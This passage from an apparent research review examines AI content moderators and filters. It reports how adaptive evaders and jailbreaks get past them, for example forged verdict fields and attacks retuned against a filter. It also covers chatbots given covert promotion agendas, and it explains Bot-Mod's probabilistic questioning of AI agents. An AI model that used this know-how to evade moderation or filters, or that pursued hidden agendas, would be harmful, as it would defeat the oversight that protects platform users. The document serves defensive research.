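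Multiplying recall by the share of flags that survive an attack gives the share of all phishing emails that a moderator would still catch. Under the combined forgery, Jev and both GPT models would catch about 44 of 100, and the GLM models about 70 to 75. Llama Guard 3 did worst, but against a different variant. Adding a sentence that gave the email an innocent purpose made it miss 62 per cent of the phishing it had caught, leaving about 20 of 100. The same sentence made Prompt Guard 2 flag more of the hidden instructions it is meant to detect. Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 on attacks of that sort, and remarks about the input's purpose may have resembled one.

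Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to the kind of judgement each task requires. Harmful requests and hidden instructions can be checked against a rule, and a forged verdict has no bearing on whether the text matches it. No single cue is decisive in phishing, so a moderator has to weigh the sender, the links, the urgency and the tone together, and an apparent verdict from another system becomes one more cue. Consistent with this explanation, forged fields that stated a verdict on the email influenced Jev, while fields that merely claimed authority had little effect.

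The decision rules offer another explanation. A message passed as a harmless request only if each of several hazard probabilities fell below 0.35, whereas it passed as a legitimate email if a single probability fell below 0.5. Jev also raised no false alarms on legitimate emails, which suggests that it was set to flag cautiously and that many of the phishing emails it caught may have scored only just above 0.5. If so, small shifts in probability would have changed more verdicts on phishing for reasons unrelated to the difference between rules and judgement. The researchers used only one judgement-based task and one collection of English emails, so the two explanations can't yet be told apart.

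Platforms' rules against slurs or the sale of named drugs are comparatively easy to check, though coded wording makes this harder. Rules against harassment, scams and undisclosed promotion require an overall judgement, so tests based on easily checked rules may make moderators of such posts look safer than they are.

### Filters that stop known attacks

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a more reassuring study, which tested chatbots together with the filters that companies put around them. It used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot produce prohibited material. Earlier work had often measured jailbreaks against the chatbot alone. This study filtered both the prompt and the answer, and counted an attack as passing only if it escaped both filters. It combined ten published attacks, seven chatbots and six filters, using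 417 harmful requests and as many harmless ones on the same topics.

Nearly every attack was detected by at least one filter. OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model used as a filter, let through no more than 9 per cent of the harmful requests under any combination of attack and chatbot. Llama Guard let through between 0 and 48 per cent. Several attacks that succeed more than 90 per cent of the time against an unprotected chatbot produce prompts so odd that a filter easily detects them.

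Detection by at least one of six filters is a generous standard, because an operator must choose filters in advance and accept their false alarms. PromptGuard, an earlier version of the Meta classifier in Li and colleagues' study, stopped nearly all attacks but also flagged every harmless request. It still had an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced set of plain harmful and harmless requests. Llama Guard did far better on that set, with a recall of 96 per cent and a false-positive rate of 6 per cent. For o3 the rates were 99 and 14 per cent.

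The other limitation is that the attackers had designed their methods to beat the chatbot, not the filters. In a small experiment, Xin and colleagues took an automated attack that keeps revising a prompt until the chatbot gives a harmful answer, and changed its goal so that the answer also had to pass OpenAI's moderation filter. With the filter in place, this change raised the success rate from 28.4 to 88.3 per cent. Without any filter, the rate was 97.6 per cent. The filter therefore cut success by about 69 percentage points against the original attack and by about 9 against the modified one.

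Xin and colleagues read this as support for filters, since the attack remained less successful and needed more attempts. But successful attacks took only slightly more rounds, 2.5 on average instead of 1.8. The experiment covers one attack, one fairly weak chatbot and a filter that missed 23 per cent of harmful requests even without a jailbreak, so a stronger filter might perform better. Still, the result of the study's one adaptive test is consistent with EvoHarmBench.

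Chatbot filters also have an advantage over moderators of posts. A jailbreak is useful only if the chatbot eventually writes the prohibited material, often in plain language, and the second filter can read it. Xin and colleagues found that this held even when the attacker approached the subject gradually over several turns. A coded post never has to be put into plain language, because its readers decode it in their heads.

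Better instructions can improve single-pass judgement on fixed tests. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes a detector that the Singapore government uses to protect its public-service chatbots. The detector instructs a general LLM to set aside any fictional, academic or technical framing, classify what remains, rate the possible harm, criticise its own draft and then give a verdict. On 929 prompts, of which 159 were attacks, seven models given these instructions reached F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.87. The best purpose-built model reached 0.80, and Prompt Guard 2 reached 0.23.

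These F1 scores are more impressive than they would be on a balanced set, because few of the prompts were attacks. When the results are converted into counts, the version using GPT-5.1 flagged 125 of the 159 attacks and only 3 of the 770 harmless prompts. The version using Gemini 3 Flash flagged 146 attacks and 37 harmless prompts. Every model did better with these instructions than with OpenAI's published ones, which ask for a verdict directly. The two sets of instructions differ in many ways, so the improvement can't be credited to self-criticism in particular.

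Letting the models reason at length before answering lowered F1 in every case. Combining the verdicts of several models raised the best score from 0.88 to 0.90, but many combinations did worse than their best member. Combining verdicts on the same text seems to have limited value, even when the models come from different companies.

Le and colleagues generated their attacks with an automated method that revised each prompt whenever it failed against the government's chatbots. They tested the detector only on the finished prompts, so the attacks were not adapted to it. An attacker who got a verdict from the detector after each attempt might do considerably better.

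### What fixed test sets hide

EvoHarmBench suggests that a fixed test ranks moderators reasonably well. The three models that missed the fewest original posts were also the three best after twelve rounds, and the other four stayed in the same order. But a fixed test gives a badly wrong estimate of how much protection moderators provide, and it can make a problem look solved when it isn't. Jian and colleagues list the ten clusters of posts where the evader did best. In two of these, the moderators had caught every original post, but after twelve rounds the evader's success rate was 94 per cent for posts diverting users to other social media and 86 per cent for posts promoting gambling sites.

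A fixed test set contains disguises that people have already used, and a model may recognise them because it was trained on many like them. The moderator's perfect score on the gambling posts showed that it could recognise those disguises, but not that it could work out the meaning of a new one, as the intended readers do.

A fixed score can mislead even without evasion. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, studied covert agendas in chatbot answers, including undisclosed product promotion. For each of ten agendas, they produced two sets of answers that differed only in topic. Classifiers trained on one set sometimes failed almost completely on the other, with an F1 below 0.15 for several agendas. Half the answers in each set contained the agenda, so in those cases the classifiers found at most about 16 per cent of the answers that contained it. They failed without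 anyone trying to fool them, because they had learned the topic instead of the agenda. Srivastav and colleagues report that LLM judges, including larger and reasoning models, also did not solve the problem of detection outside controlled conditions.

Adaptive tests can also mislead, especially when the simulated evader is weak. In an early run, Li and colleagues had a language model translate harmful requests into Chinese, and the translations seemed to evade the LLM moderators far more often than they evaded Jev. But the translator had silently refused 43 per cent of the requests, and the gap disappeared once the translations were complete. GPT-5.5 did poorly as an evader in EvoHarmBench for a similar reason, and a test that used only GPT-5.5 would have made Gemini look very hard to evade.

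Evasion also depends on how freely the evader can change the request. Li and colleagues ran their own adaptive search, in which the evader could add phrases from a list of nine but could not reword the request itself. With up to eight queries per request, it succeeded on 11 of 50 requests against GPT-6 Astra and 5 of 50 against Jev. It did about as well when it saw only the verdict, without the moderator's probabilities, succeeding on 14 and 4 requests respectively. These small samples are weak evidence that hiding a moderator's probabilities offers little protection if the user can still see whether a post went up.

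The adaptive tests of moderators and filters all concern harm that a careful reader can find in the text. Someone hiding their intent, such as a paid promoter, doesn't need twelve rounds of feedback, because the first draft already looks harmless. Srivastav and colleagues could label covert promotion without guessing at its purpose only because they had given the chatbots their agendas.

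## Experiments with people on which questions liars find hard

The kettle promoter's post looks harmless, so a detector that works by questioning needs a question that he and an honest customer would answer differently. Psychologists have long looked for such questions, mainly to help police and security officers interview suspects. Al-Lawati and colleagues drew on that research for Bot-Mod's probes. In a typical experiment, the researchers tell some participants to lie and others to tell the truth, so they know who is lying, which a platform almost never does.

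### How well people detect lies unaided

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. It left out studies that trained the judges or gave them aids such as a polygraph. In a typical study, about 40 judges each assessed 16 statements lasting under a minute, usually with equal numbers of lies and truths. On average, the judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

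The judges recognised 47 per cent of lies and 61 per cent of truths. If a lie counts as a violation, that is a recall of 47 per cent and a false-positive rate of 39 per cent. The average d′ was 0.24. If a forum questioned 1,000 authors, 50 of whom were lying, judges of average ability would catch about 24 of the liars and wrongly suspect about 370 honest authors.

Experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes an analysis by Bond and DePaulo in which judges with relevant professional experience did no better than the rest. The best individual score, about 75 per cent, was no higher than guessing could have produced among so many people. Judges who took part in the conversation were not significantly more accurate than outsiders who observed it. In experiments that compared judges who had already seen or heard the speaker with judges who had not,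 the first group was right 56 per cent of the time and the second 52 per cent. This weakly supports letting a moderator read an account's history.

The most encouraging result for a moderator that works only with text is that judges who read a transcript did about as well as judges who heard the speaker, with or without video. Judges who saw only silent video did worst, barely better than chance. A moderator therefore loses little by not seeing the author's face, though these transcripts recorded speech, whereas the author of a written answer can compose and edit it.

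*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested whether people detect lies poorly because they rely on the wrong signs or because liars give few signs to rely on. Judges strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59), which is a doubtful sign. A moderator that relied on it would suspect people who write clumsily or in a second language. But if liars give few signs, better judges will not help much, and the interviewer has to ask for something that liars find harder to provide than honest people do.

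### Questions the liar did not expect

Liars who expect an interview can prepare for the obvious questions. *Outsmarting the Liars* (Vrij, Leal and colleagues, 2009) tested whether less obvious questions would expose them. The researchers interviewed pairs of people who said they had eaten lunch together at a restaurant, though some pairs were lying. The interviewer saw each person alone, began with questions that liars would expect, and then asked about the restaurant's layout and the timing of events. Each person also had to draw the layout.

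Two people who really had lunch together can both answer from memory. Two liars can agree in advance on what they ate, but probably not on where the kitchen door was. Liars' answers matched less well than truth tellers' only on the unexpected questions. By comparing the answers within each pair, the researchers could classify up to 80 per cent of participants correctly, according to the abstract quoted in *What's a good trick for outsmarting liars?* (2011). That is far better than 54 per cent, but it was the best result from several kinds of answer. The drawings worked particularly well.

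Later researchers adapted the idea to people interviewed without a partner. In *Sorting the liars from the truth tellers*, the interviewer asked questions in pairs on the same theme. One followed the way people normally recall events, and the other required them to consider the events from a different place or point in time. CREST's *Interview Tactics*, a guide from a British centre for security research, distinguishes questions about outcomes from questions about process, and cites a study in which liars gave more detail than truth tellers about outcomes and less about process. On the cooking forum, a moderator using this approach would ask less about how well the kettle boils and more about how its owner chose it.

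This extension has had mixed results. *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* reports the experiment closest to concealed intent on a platform. Some participants planned to install a virus on a networked computer, and others planned to install a presentation program. Before they could act, an accomplice of the researchers stopped them and asked both expected and unexpected questions about their plans. Those planning to install the virus gave a cover story, and the others told the truth. Neither human coders nor software found any difference in how plausible or detailed the two groups' answers were. The unexpected questions produced longer answers that were no more revealing.

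The results may differ because the restaurant experiment had a second witness and the virus experiment did not. Inconsistency between two people's accounts is easier to measure than implausibility in one person's. The type of lie may also matter. A saboteur who says he is installing a presentation program can describe a real program and a sensible reason for wanting it. Similarly, the kettle promoter may own the kettle and like it, in which case he needs to conceal only the payment.

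Even if a question makes liars answer differently, the judge may not notice. Liu, Granhag and colleagues (2010) found in *Can You Remember What Was in Your Pocket When You Were Stung* that children's willingness to answer unexpected questions helped distinguish liars from truth tellers. But adults who watched children answer those questions detected lies no better than adults who watched children answer expected ones. A detector that questions authors therefore needs a way to interpret the answers as well as good questions.

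### Details that someone could check

Another technique, called the verifiability approach, relies on what liars leave out. Liars need details to sound convincing, but any detail that an investigator can check could expose them, so they may offer vivid details that nobody can verify.

In *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details* (Nahari, Vrij and Fisher, 2014), 38 people wrote either a truthful or a false account of their activities during a recent half-hour. Two coders counted the details that an investigator could and could not check. Liars gave fewer checkable details than truth tellers but as many uncheckable ones.

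A detail is checkable if it concerns something the writer did with an identifiable person, something an identifiable person witnessed, or something that left a record, such as a card payment. In one practice statement, a student described buying a sandwich on campus. His exchange with the person at the counter was checkable because an investigator could identify that person. His remark that he had felt overwhelmed did not count as a detail at all.

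A liar who knows about the method could try to defeat it by inventing checkable details. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher tested this in *The verifiability approach*, using written statements from 44 people who had committed a mock crime and 43 who had not. They warned half of the participants that the investigator would look for checkable details. The warning led truth tellers to add such details but had no such effect on liars, presumably because the investigator could discover that a witness was invented. Among those warned, truth tellers gave an average of 17.9 checkable details and liars 7.0, a difference of 1.14 standard deviations (d = 1.14). This d is equivalent to d′ for a detector that flags everyone below some number of details.

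In *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021) repeated the forewarned part of the experiment with 72 people in Amsterdam, after publishing their plan. The liars stole and copied an exam, while the truth tellers went about ordinary business on campus for 15 minutes. The researchers then told all participants that they were suspects and that an interviewer would check their statements. Participants had ten minutes to prepare and believed that convincing the interviewer would enter them in a draw for €35.

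Truth tellers again gave more checkable details, averaging 7.2 against the liars' 3.8, but d was only 0.50, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.98. Truth tellers in the original experiment had 30 minutes of activity to describe, so the shorter period in the replication may explain part of the drop. Replications also often find smaller effects than original experiments. This one was much needed because a review had found 13 published reports on the method, all with at least one of its three inventors as an author. Verschuere is a long-standing collaborator of two of the inventors, but the advance plan left less room for favourable choices in the analysis.

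Verschuere and colleagues also found that counting all details, checkable or not, separated the groups better than counting only the checkable ones, with a d of 0.80. They found the same pattern in the original data, where d was 1.56 for all details and 1.14 for checkable ones. Sorting details by whether anyone could check them may therefore add nothing.

Two meta-analyses found that liars give fewer checkable details than truth-tellers, with a moderate effect size. *The verifiability approach: A meta-analysis* (2021) covers 1,532 people and reports an effect size of 0.42. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* combines 28 comparisons and reports 0.49. Neither supported the original theory's suggestion that liars also give more uncheckable details. The effect was substantially larger for suspects' alibis, which makes the finding less useful to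 moderators, since most posts aren't alibis.

The table shows roughly what these differences would mean for a detector. The third column gives the best accuracy possible when half the people are lying. The last column gives the share of liars the detector would catch if it also flagged 5 per cent of honest people.

| Basis for the decision | d or d′ | Best accuracy (%) | Liars caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
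| Unaided judgement, Bond and DePaulo | 0.24 | 55 | 8 |
| Checkable details, original forewarned group | 1.14 | 72 | 31 |
| Checkable details, replication | 0.50 | 60 | 13 |
| All details, replication | 0.80 | 66 | 20 |
| Checkable details, 2021 meta-analysis | 0.42 | 58 | 11 |
| Checkable details, larger set of comparisons | 0.49 | 60 | 12 |

The last two columns are calculated and again assume normal distributions. Real counts are more lopsided, and many honest people in the replication gave very few checkable details, so a strict limit on false alarms could be even harder to meet. Even if the effect were as large as in the original study, the count would miss about two-thirds of liars at that limit. A moderator could use the count as one piece of evidence among several, but shouldn't remove a post based on it alone.

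### Liars who are prepared

Bond and DePaulo found that preparation helps liars slightly. In 15 studies that varied preparation, judges were about 0.14 standard deviations less accurate when speakers had planned what to say. The effect is small partly because judges do so badly against unprepared liars that their accuracy can't fall much further. Preparation could reduce accuracy more for a method that depends on surprise.

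Forewarning is a stronger test because it tells the liar what the interviewer is looking for. The verifiability approach has held up fairly well, since the replication found a difference even though every liar had been warned. But many participants doubted the warning, probably because they knew that psychologists can't obtain security footage or search phones. Only 33 of the 72 thought it likely that anyone would check their details. Among those 33 the difference was a little larger, at 0.64, but the group was too small to rule out the possibility that there was no effect.

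Motivation may be a bigger problem. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* found a smaller effect in experiments that gave people an incentive to appear credible, and a paid promoter has that incentive. He can also practise by trying many answers and seeing which ones pass. The liars in the Amsterdam experiment had ten minutes to prepare and wrote one statement, so even if they knew the principle behind the method, they couldn't learn from feedback. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about adaptive evasion.

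### Drawing out information and pressing for confessions

Some interview techniques have other purposes. The Scharff technique aims to make someone who has information reveal more of it than he realises. Instead of asking a direct question, the interviewer states a claim confidently and lets the other person confirm or correct it. The technique is named after Hanns Scharff, a German interrogator of captured Allied airmen in the Second World War, who was known for a friendly manner and for seeming to know everything already.

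Scharff's method is a way to learn new information, not a test for lies. Its success doesn't imply that liars and truth tellers respond differently. For example, a moderator might remark that the manufacturer had presumably supplied the kettle. Both an honest customer and a careful promoter would correct this. A remark about a smaller point, such as which model the company was promoting that month, might work better if the promoter corrected it with knowledge that a customer would lack. The method also conflicts with the use of checkable details. Appearing well informed is central to it, and CREST advises investigators not to use checkable details if they want to appear to know more than they do.

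The Reid technique, which American police have used widely, aims to get a confession. The interviewer first talks to the suspect without accusing him and judges, partly from his behaviour, whether he is lying. An interviewer who decides that the suspect is lying then tells him he is guilty, cuts off denials and suggests excuses that make the offence easier to admit. AgentXposed, a system that questions AI agents, borrows from this technique.

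Critics object to both stages. The initial judgement depends on telling lies from truth, which most people can hardly do, and a suspect's nerves can mislead the interviewer. Bond and DePaulo found that judges watching silent video believed 47 per cent of speakers who had a strong motive to be believed, compared with 54 per cent of speakers who did not. An innocent suspect has a very strong motive to be believed. If interviewers were no better than the average judge, they would take 39 of every 100 truthful people into the accusatory stage. Specially trained interviewers might do better, but experienced judges showed no advantage, which is a reason for doubt.

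The second stage can then turn the mistake into false evidence. Some innocent people confess because they are exhausted, because they think confessing is the quickest way out, or because the interviewer has persuaded them that they must have done it. DNA evidence has cleared prisoners who had confessed. A confession obtained under pressure therefore can't show that the interviewer's first judgement was right.

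A forum moderator has much less power over a person than a detective in a closed room, so false confessions are less likely. But an operator who treats every admission as proof could still accept false ones, particularly if members learn that admitting to a minor breach gets the post restored sooner.

### Written exchanges with anonymous users

Participants in the Amsterdam experiment wrote by hand in a room, with a single chance to convince the interviewer, while a forum member can take an hour, search the web, ask a colleague or have a chatbot draft the reply. This difference is a larger obstacle to applying the findings to forums than the written format is. The original experiments on checkable details and their replication also used written statements, and Bond and DePaulo's judges did about as well with transcripts as with recordings.

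Extra time to answer weakens unexpected questions more than other kinds. Someone who claims to have eaten at a restaurant can find photographs of its dining room online, and someone who claims to own a kettle can read the manual. A short deadline would limit this, but it would also penalize honest members who were away. Questions also stop being unexpected once members share them, and Bot-Mod uses a fixed set. An operator would need a large and changing supply of questions, ideally tied to details of each post.

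The comparison between partners is also hard to reproduce, because most posts have one author and describe nothing that a second member witnessed. It could still be useful when several accounts claim to have attended the same event, or when one person runs several accounts and has to keep their stories consistent. But that person can copy answers from one account to another, which the restaurant liars could not do because the interviewer saw them separately.

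Counting details has a different weakness. In the replication, the total number of details was the best measure because inventing them takes effort and carries risk. A language model removes the effort, since it can supply as many details as the liar wants in seconds. The risk remains only if someone will check them, and a platform can't easily find the shop assistant who sold a kettle. Even then, an anonymous user has little to lose from a false detail, since he can abandon the account.

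Honest anonymous users may also refuse to give checkable details, because such details connect the writer to an identifiable person, place or record, which a pseudonym is meant to prevent. Someone writing about an abusive partner, for example, has good reason to leave out names, dates and places. A detector that treated missing details as a sign of lying would be most likely to wrongly flag the people who most need anonymity. None of the experiments on checkable details described here measured how often honest users refuse for this reason, because their honest participants had a strong incentive to prove where they had been.

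CREST warns that some details can be checked without proving the account. Confirming that a person exists, for example, doesn't show that he attended the event. Similarly, a receipt would show that the forum member bought the kettle, but not that nobody paid her to praise it. The moderator would need to ask a question whose true answer depends on whether she was paid.

Platforms have some records that laboratory interviewers lacked. If a member says she has never recommended the brand before, the platform can search her posts, including deleted ones if it keeps them. It may also be able to tell whether she controls other accounts that praise the same kettle. Her answers about her posting history are therefore easier to check than her answers about her kitchen, and she knows the platform could check them.

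## How a moderator can weigh an author's answers

In the interview experiments, liars' answers differed only moderately from honest people's, and no single answer was enough to identify a liar. A moderator that questions authors therefore has to combine the weak evidence from several answers with the evidence from the post itself. Probability theory gives an exact rule for combining them and also shows when questioning cannot work. Bot-Mod, the detector that Al-Lawati and colleagues built to question AI agents, uses a version of this rule.

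### What one answer is worth

An answer is evidence only if harmful and harmless authors tend to answer differently. Suppose the forum's moderator asks the kettle's owner which other kettles she considered, and that 75 per cent of paid promoters would name no rival product, compared with 25 per cent of ordinary customers. Promoters are then three times as likely as customers to name no rival, so that answer has a likelihood ratio of 3. An answer that names a rival has a ratio of one third, which is evidence that the author is a customer. If both groups answered in the same way, every answer would have a ratio of 1 and the moderator would learn nothing, however evasive the answer sounded.

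The moderator also needs a starting estimate, or prior, of how likely the author is to be a promoter. The calculation is simplest in odds, which are the probability that the author is a promoter divided by the probability that she is not. If 2 per cent of the authors questioned are promoters, the odds start at 0.02/0.98, or 1 to 49. The moderator then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each answer.

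| Answers so far, each with a ratio of 3 | Odds | Probability of a promoter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.061 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.551 | 36 |
| 4 | 1.653 | 62 |

After three suspicious answers, the author is still more likely to be innocent than not. The multiplication is also valid only if the answers are independent, meaning that among promoters, or among customers, one answer doesn't help predict the next.

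Real promoters would take longer to identify than the table implies, because a promoter would name a rival in a quarter of his answers, and each of those cancels out a suspicious one. On average, his suspicious answers would outnumber his reassuring ones by one for every two questions, so the moderator would need about eight questions to reach 62 per cent.

The interview experiments suggest that realistic questions would be weaker than these. In the Amsterdam replication, the count of checkable details separated liars from truth tellers with a d of 0.50. If each answer carried that much evidence, and the scores followed normal curves, a moderator who initially gave a promoter a 2 per cent chance of being one would need about 31 independent answers, on average, to reach even odds, which is more than anyone will give about a kettle. Questioning is therefore more promising when the post already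 looks somewhat suspicious, or when the moderator has much better questions.

### When to stop asking

Some authors make their intentions clear quickly, so asking everyone the same number of questions wastes effort. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test, which multiplies the likelihood ratios together as observations arrive and stops when the product crosses an upper or lower limit. If an operator will tolerate a false-positive rate f and is willing to miss a share m of violations, the limits are usually set as follows:

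upper limit = (1 − m) / f

lower limit = m / (1 − f)

*ConSol* (2025) applies the test to repeated answers from a language model. Its example sets f at 5 per cent and m at 10 per cent, which gives limits of 18 and about 0.105. For the kettle questions, the moderator would flag an author who had given three more suspicious answers than reassuring ones, because 3 × 3 × 3 is 27, which is above 18. It would clear an author who had given three more reassuring answers than suspicious ones.

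This test would classify about 96 per cent of authors correctly after an average of 5.6 questions. A moderator that asked everyone the same number of questions would need to ask 11 each to be as accurate. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. The proof covers a choice between two fully specified possibilities, and the usual version assumes independent observations.

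The saving comes from the authors who are easy to classify. In the example, 44 per cent of authors reach one of the limits after three questions, and the rest need more, some of them many more. A moderator that must stop at three would have to decide the other 56 per cent on weaker evidence.

Harmful authors also differ from one another. A promoter, a swindler and a propagandist may answer the same question quite differently, so no single probability of a given answer applies to all of them. One solution, which *Almost optimal sequential tests of discrete composite hypotheses* (2012) discusses, is to take a weighted average of the answer's probability under each harmful possibility and compare it with the answer's probability under the harmless one.

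Wald's limits control error rates but don't depend on how common violations are. If 2 per cent of authors are promoters, an author who reaches a combined ratio of 27 has only a 36 per cent chance of being one, as in the table. Nearly two-thirds of the moderator's flags would be wrong, even though it would be right about 96 per cent of all authors. An operator who wants to avoid wrongful flags can instead stop the questioning when the probability of a violation is high enough, but going from 2 to 98 per cent requires a combined ratio of about 2,400, or eight suspicious answers with no reassuring ones.

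### Evaders who answer like everyone else

If promoters learn to match customers on every question, the moderator's evidence stays at zero however many questions it asks.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, set out the mathematics for a related problem. They wanted to know whether a detector can distinguish machine-written from human text, but their argument applies to any two sources of text. It uses a measure called total variation distance, written δ, which is 0 when the two sources produce every text equally often and 1 when they have no texts in common. For a detector that receives a single text, even the best possible one,

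recall ≤ false-positive rate + δ

The kettle question has a δ of 0.5. Suppose promoters improve until 55 per cent of them avoid naming a rival, compared with 45 per cent of customers, so that δ falls to 0.1. A moderator that accepts a 5 per cent false-positive rate can then catch at most 15 per cent of promoters from one answer.

Chakraborty and colleagues are optimistic because more samples always help as long as δ is above zero. They have in mind something like a social media account with many posts. But the number of samples needed grows with 1/δ². When δ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the number of questions needed on average to make a promoter look more likely guilty than innocent rises from 8 to 200. A moderator that can ask only three questions therefore gains almost nothing against a close imitation, even though it could detect one in theory.

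A moderator that hasn't been updated for the change does even worse. It still counts naming a rival as evidence of innocence, but promoters who now answer like customers name rivals most of the time. If the moderator initially put the chance that such a promoter's post was harmful at 40 per cent, three typical answers would lower that estimate to about 11 per cent. Questioning would then make these promoters look innocent, so an operator would have to keep measuring how recent evaders answer.

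This limit applies to whatever the moderator compares. If the moderator also checks the answers against the platform's records, a promoter needs both answers and a posting history that resemble a customer's.

### Related answers and consistent stories

Answers from one author are rarely independent. If the moderator asks three versions of the same question and gets the same reply each time, the second and third replies add no information. The correct probability in the example would then be 6 per cent, but a moderator that multiplied all three ratios would report 36 per cent. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to samples that fall into related groups. More samples are needed when the groups are larger or when the samples within each group depend more strongly on one another.

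They also tested a simple classifier on passages by journalists and Wikipedia writers and on machine-written equivalents. When it received two independent passages from the same source instead of one, the chance that it ranked a machine-written sample above a human one rose from 73 to 97 per cent. If the scores follow normal curves, a second sample of equal quality should raise that chance to only about 81 per cent, so something else in the experiment probably contributed. An author's second answer should add even less, because it concerns the same post and may come from the same cover story.

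Evidence can also accumulate at different rates for different authors. *On the Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Hidden Markov Models* (2022) analyses observations that depend on a hidden, changing state. It shows that the length of the test depends on the average slope of the logarithm of the combined ratio, and that this slope can take several values. For a moderator, the average number of questions could therefore hide the difference between authors whose answers are informative and those who would need more questions than any reasonable limit allows.

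Dependence between answers can also help the moderator, because a liar has to make the answers fit together. *Complex Questionnaires* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2014) analyses someone who wants to pass a questionnaire dishonestly but only partly understands its rules. In its example, a scholar qualifies by being interested in at least two of three fields: law, economics and history. If the questionnaire asks about the fields directly, a cheat only needs to notice that anyone who denies an interest in one field must claim the other two.

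The questionnaire could instead ask whether the scholar knows three particular books, each of interest only to people who follow two of the fields. Qualifying scholars know either all three books or exactly one. A cheat who can detect only rules linking one answer to another finds none. If he guesses, he passes half the time, because four of the eight possible combinations are acceptable. A cheat who can work out how two answers determine the third passes every time.

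In this example, a moderator can lose evidence by scoring answers separately. Suppose the four acceptable combinations are equally common among honest, qualifying scholars. These scholars then say yes to each book half the time, as guessers do, and even two of their answers taken together look like guesses. Each answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, so multiplying the ratios would produce no evidence, although half the guessers have given a combination that no qualifying scholar would give.

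Glazer and Rubinstein prove that when there are many acceptable profiles, a sufficiently complex questionnaire can reduce a cheat's chance of success almost to zero. The proof assumes that the cheat can notice patterns in the accepted responses but can't copy a whole response or work out what kind of person would give it. If he knew all the acceptable responses, he would always pass.

Those limitations may not apply on a forum. Members may discuss the answers that got their posts approved, and a promoter can answer as he imagines an ordinary customer would. Keeping his story consistent takes effort, but much less if he uses a language model and gives it his earlier answers.

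### From answers to a verdict in Bot-Mod

Al-Lawati and colleagues designed Bot-Mod for Moltbook, where both the authors and the moderator are language models. Bot-Mod distinguishes five intents, of which only organic contribution, meaning sincere participation, is harmless. The four harmful ones are subtle product promotion, narrative pushing (moving opinion towards a position while appearing even-handed), elicitation of sensitive details such as passwords, and spam. Human annotators settled on this list after reading patterns that GPT-5-mini had identified in agents' posting histories.

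Bot-Mod begins with a prior based on the post. It gives the moderator model, Qwen3-8B in the main tests, the post and the name of the community, and asks for the most likely intent. Software then reads the probability p(t) that the model assigned to each label t. Bot-Mod converts these into the prior P₀(t):

P₀(t) = 0.9 × p(t)^(1/T) / Σₛ p(s)^(1/T) + 0.02, with T = 7.86

The sum runs over all five intents. The temperature T corrects for overconfidence by bringing the probabilities closer together. For the prior to be 0.60 for organic contribution and 0.15 for narrative pushing, the model's uncorrected probability for organic contribution must be about 127,000 times its probability for narrative pushing. Al-Lawati and colleagues chose the T that gave the true intents in their training data the highest probability, so such a large correction means that the model often gave a wrong label a very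 high probability.

The 0.02 is each intent's equal share of a 10 per cent reserve. Without it, an intent could start with a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence could raise by multiplication. The reserve also caps the prior for organic contribution at 0.92, so Bot-Mod cannot clear an author at the 98 per cent level from the post alone.

Bot-Mod then uses up to three probes, each based on a different interview technique. It asks an unexpected question about process, then requests checkable details, then makes a confident claim about the agent's purpose for the agent to correct. It picks each probe at random from four wordings, which gives 64 possible combinations. An agent therefore can't know exactly what it will be asked, though it has only twelve probes to learn.

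Bot-Mod measures how likely an answer would be from an author with each intent, rather than asking the moderator model whether the answer sounds honest. For each of the five intents, it opens a fresh session and tells the moderator model that it is an agent in the community with that intent. It shows the model the post and the probe, then supplies the author's actual answer as if the model were writing it. The model generates no text. Instead, software reads the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) and adds up the logarithms of those probabilities. The total for intent t and probe k is ℓₖ(t).

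This procedure makes it harder for an author to avoid detection by claiming innocence. A model that judges the answers may accept such a claim as true, but in Bot-Mod the claim helps the author only if sincere agents are more likely than harmful ones to answer in those words. The five goal descriptions have the same form so that their length doesn't affect the comparison.

Bot-Mod divides each of these totals by the number of tokens in the answer, nₖ, because the difference between two intents would otherwise grow with the answer's length. If an answer's natural-log probability is on average 0.08 higher per token under narrative pushing than under organic contribution, then 20 tokens would favour narrative pushing by 5 to 1, and 200 tokens by almost 9 million to 1. The second figure is far too high, because the words in an answer largely follow from one another and the moderator model only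 roughly imitates the author.

Some goal descriptions may also make almost any answer more probable. If the instruction to participate sincerely made ordinary friendly prose more likely, every answer would raise the score for organic contribution, whoever wrote it. Bot-Mod removes this advantage by subtracting a base rate, μₖ(t), which it estimates from training answers to the same type of probe. The resulting centred score is positive if the answer fits intent t better than usual. Most of the training answers came from sincere agents, who wrote 240 of the 378 training items.

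The update after probe k is

Pₖ(t) ∝ Pₖ₋₁(t) × exp(β × [ℓₖ(t)/nₖ − μₖ(t)]), with β = 15.4

The ∝ means that Bot-Mod rescales the five results so that they add up to 1. The weight β sets how much each answer counts. Since the score is an average per token, a β of 15.4 gives every answer the weight of about 15 independent tokens, whether it contains 20 or 200. The difference of 0.08 then becomes a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. Al-Lawati and colleagues again chose the value of β that best predicted the true intents in the training data.

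Dividing by length also discards the total number of details, which was the best measure in the Amsterdam replication. Bot-Mod can detect a vague answer, but it gives a long, detailed answer no more weight than a short one with the same average score.

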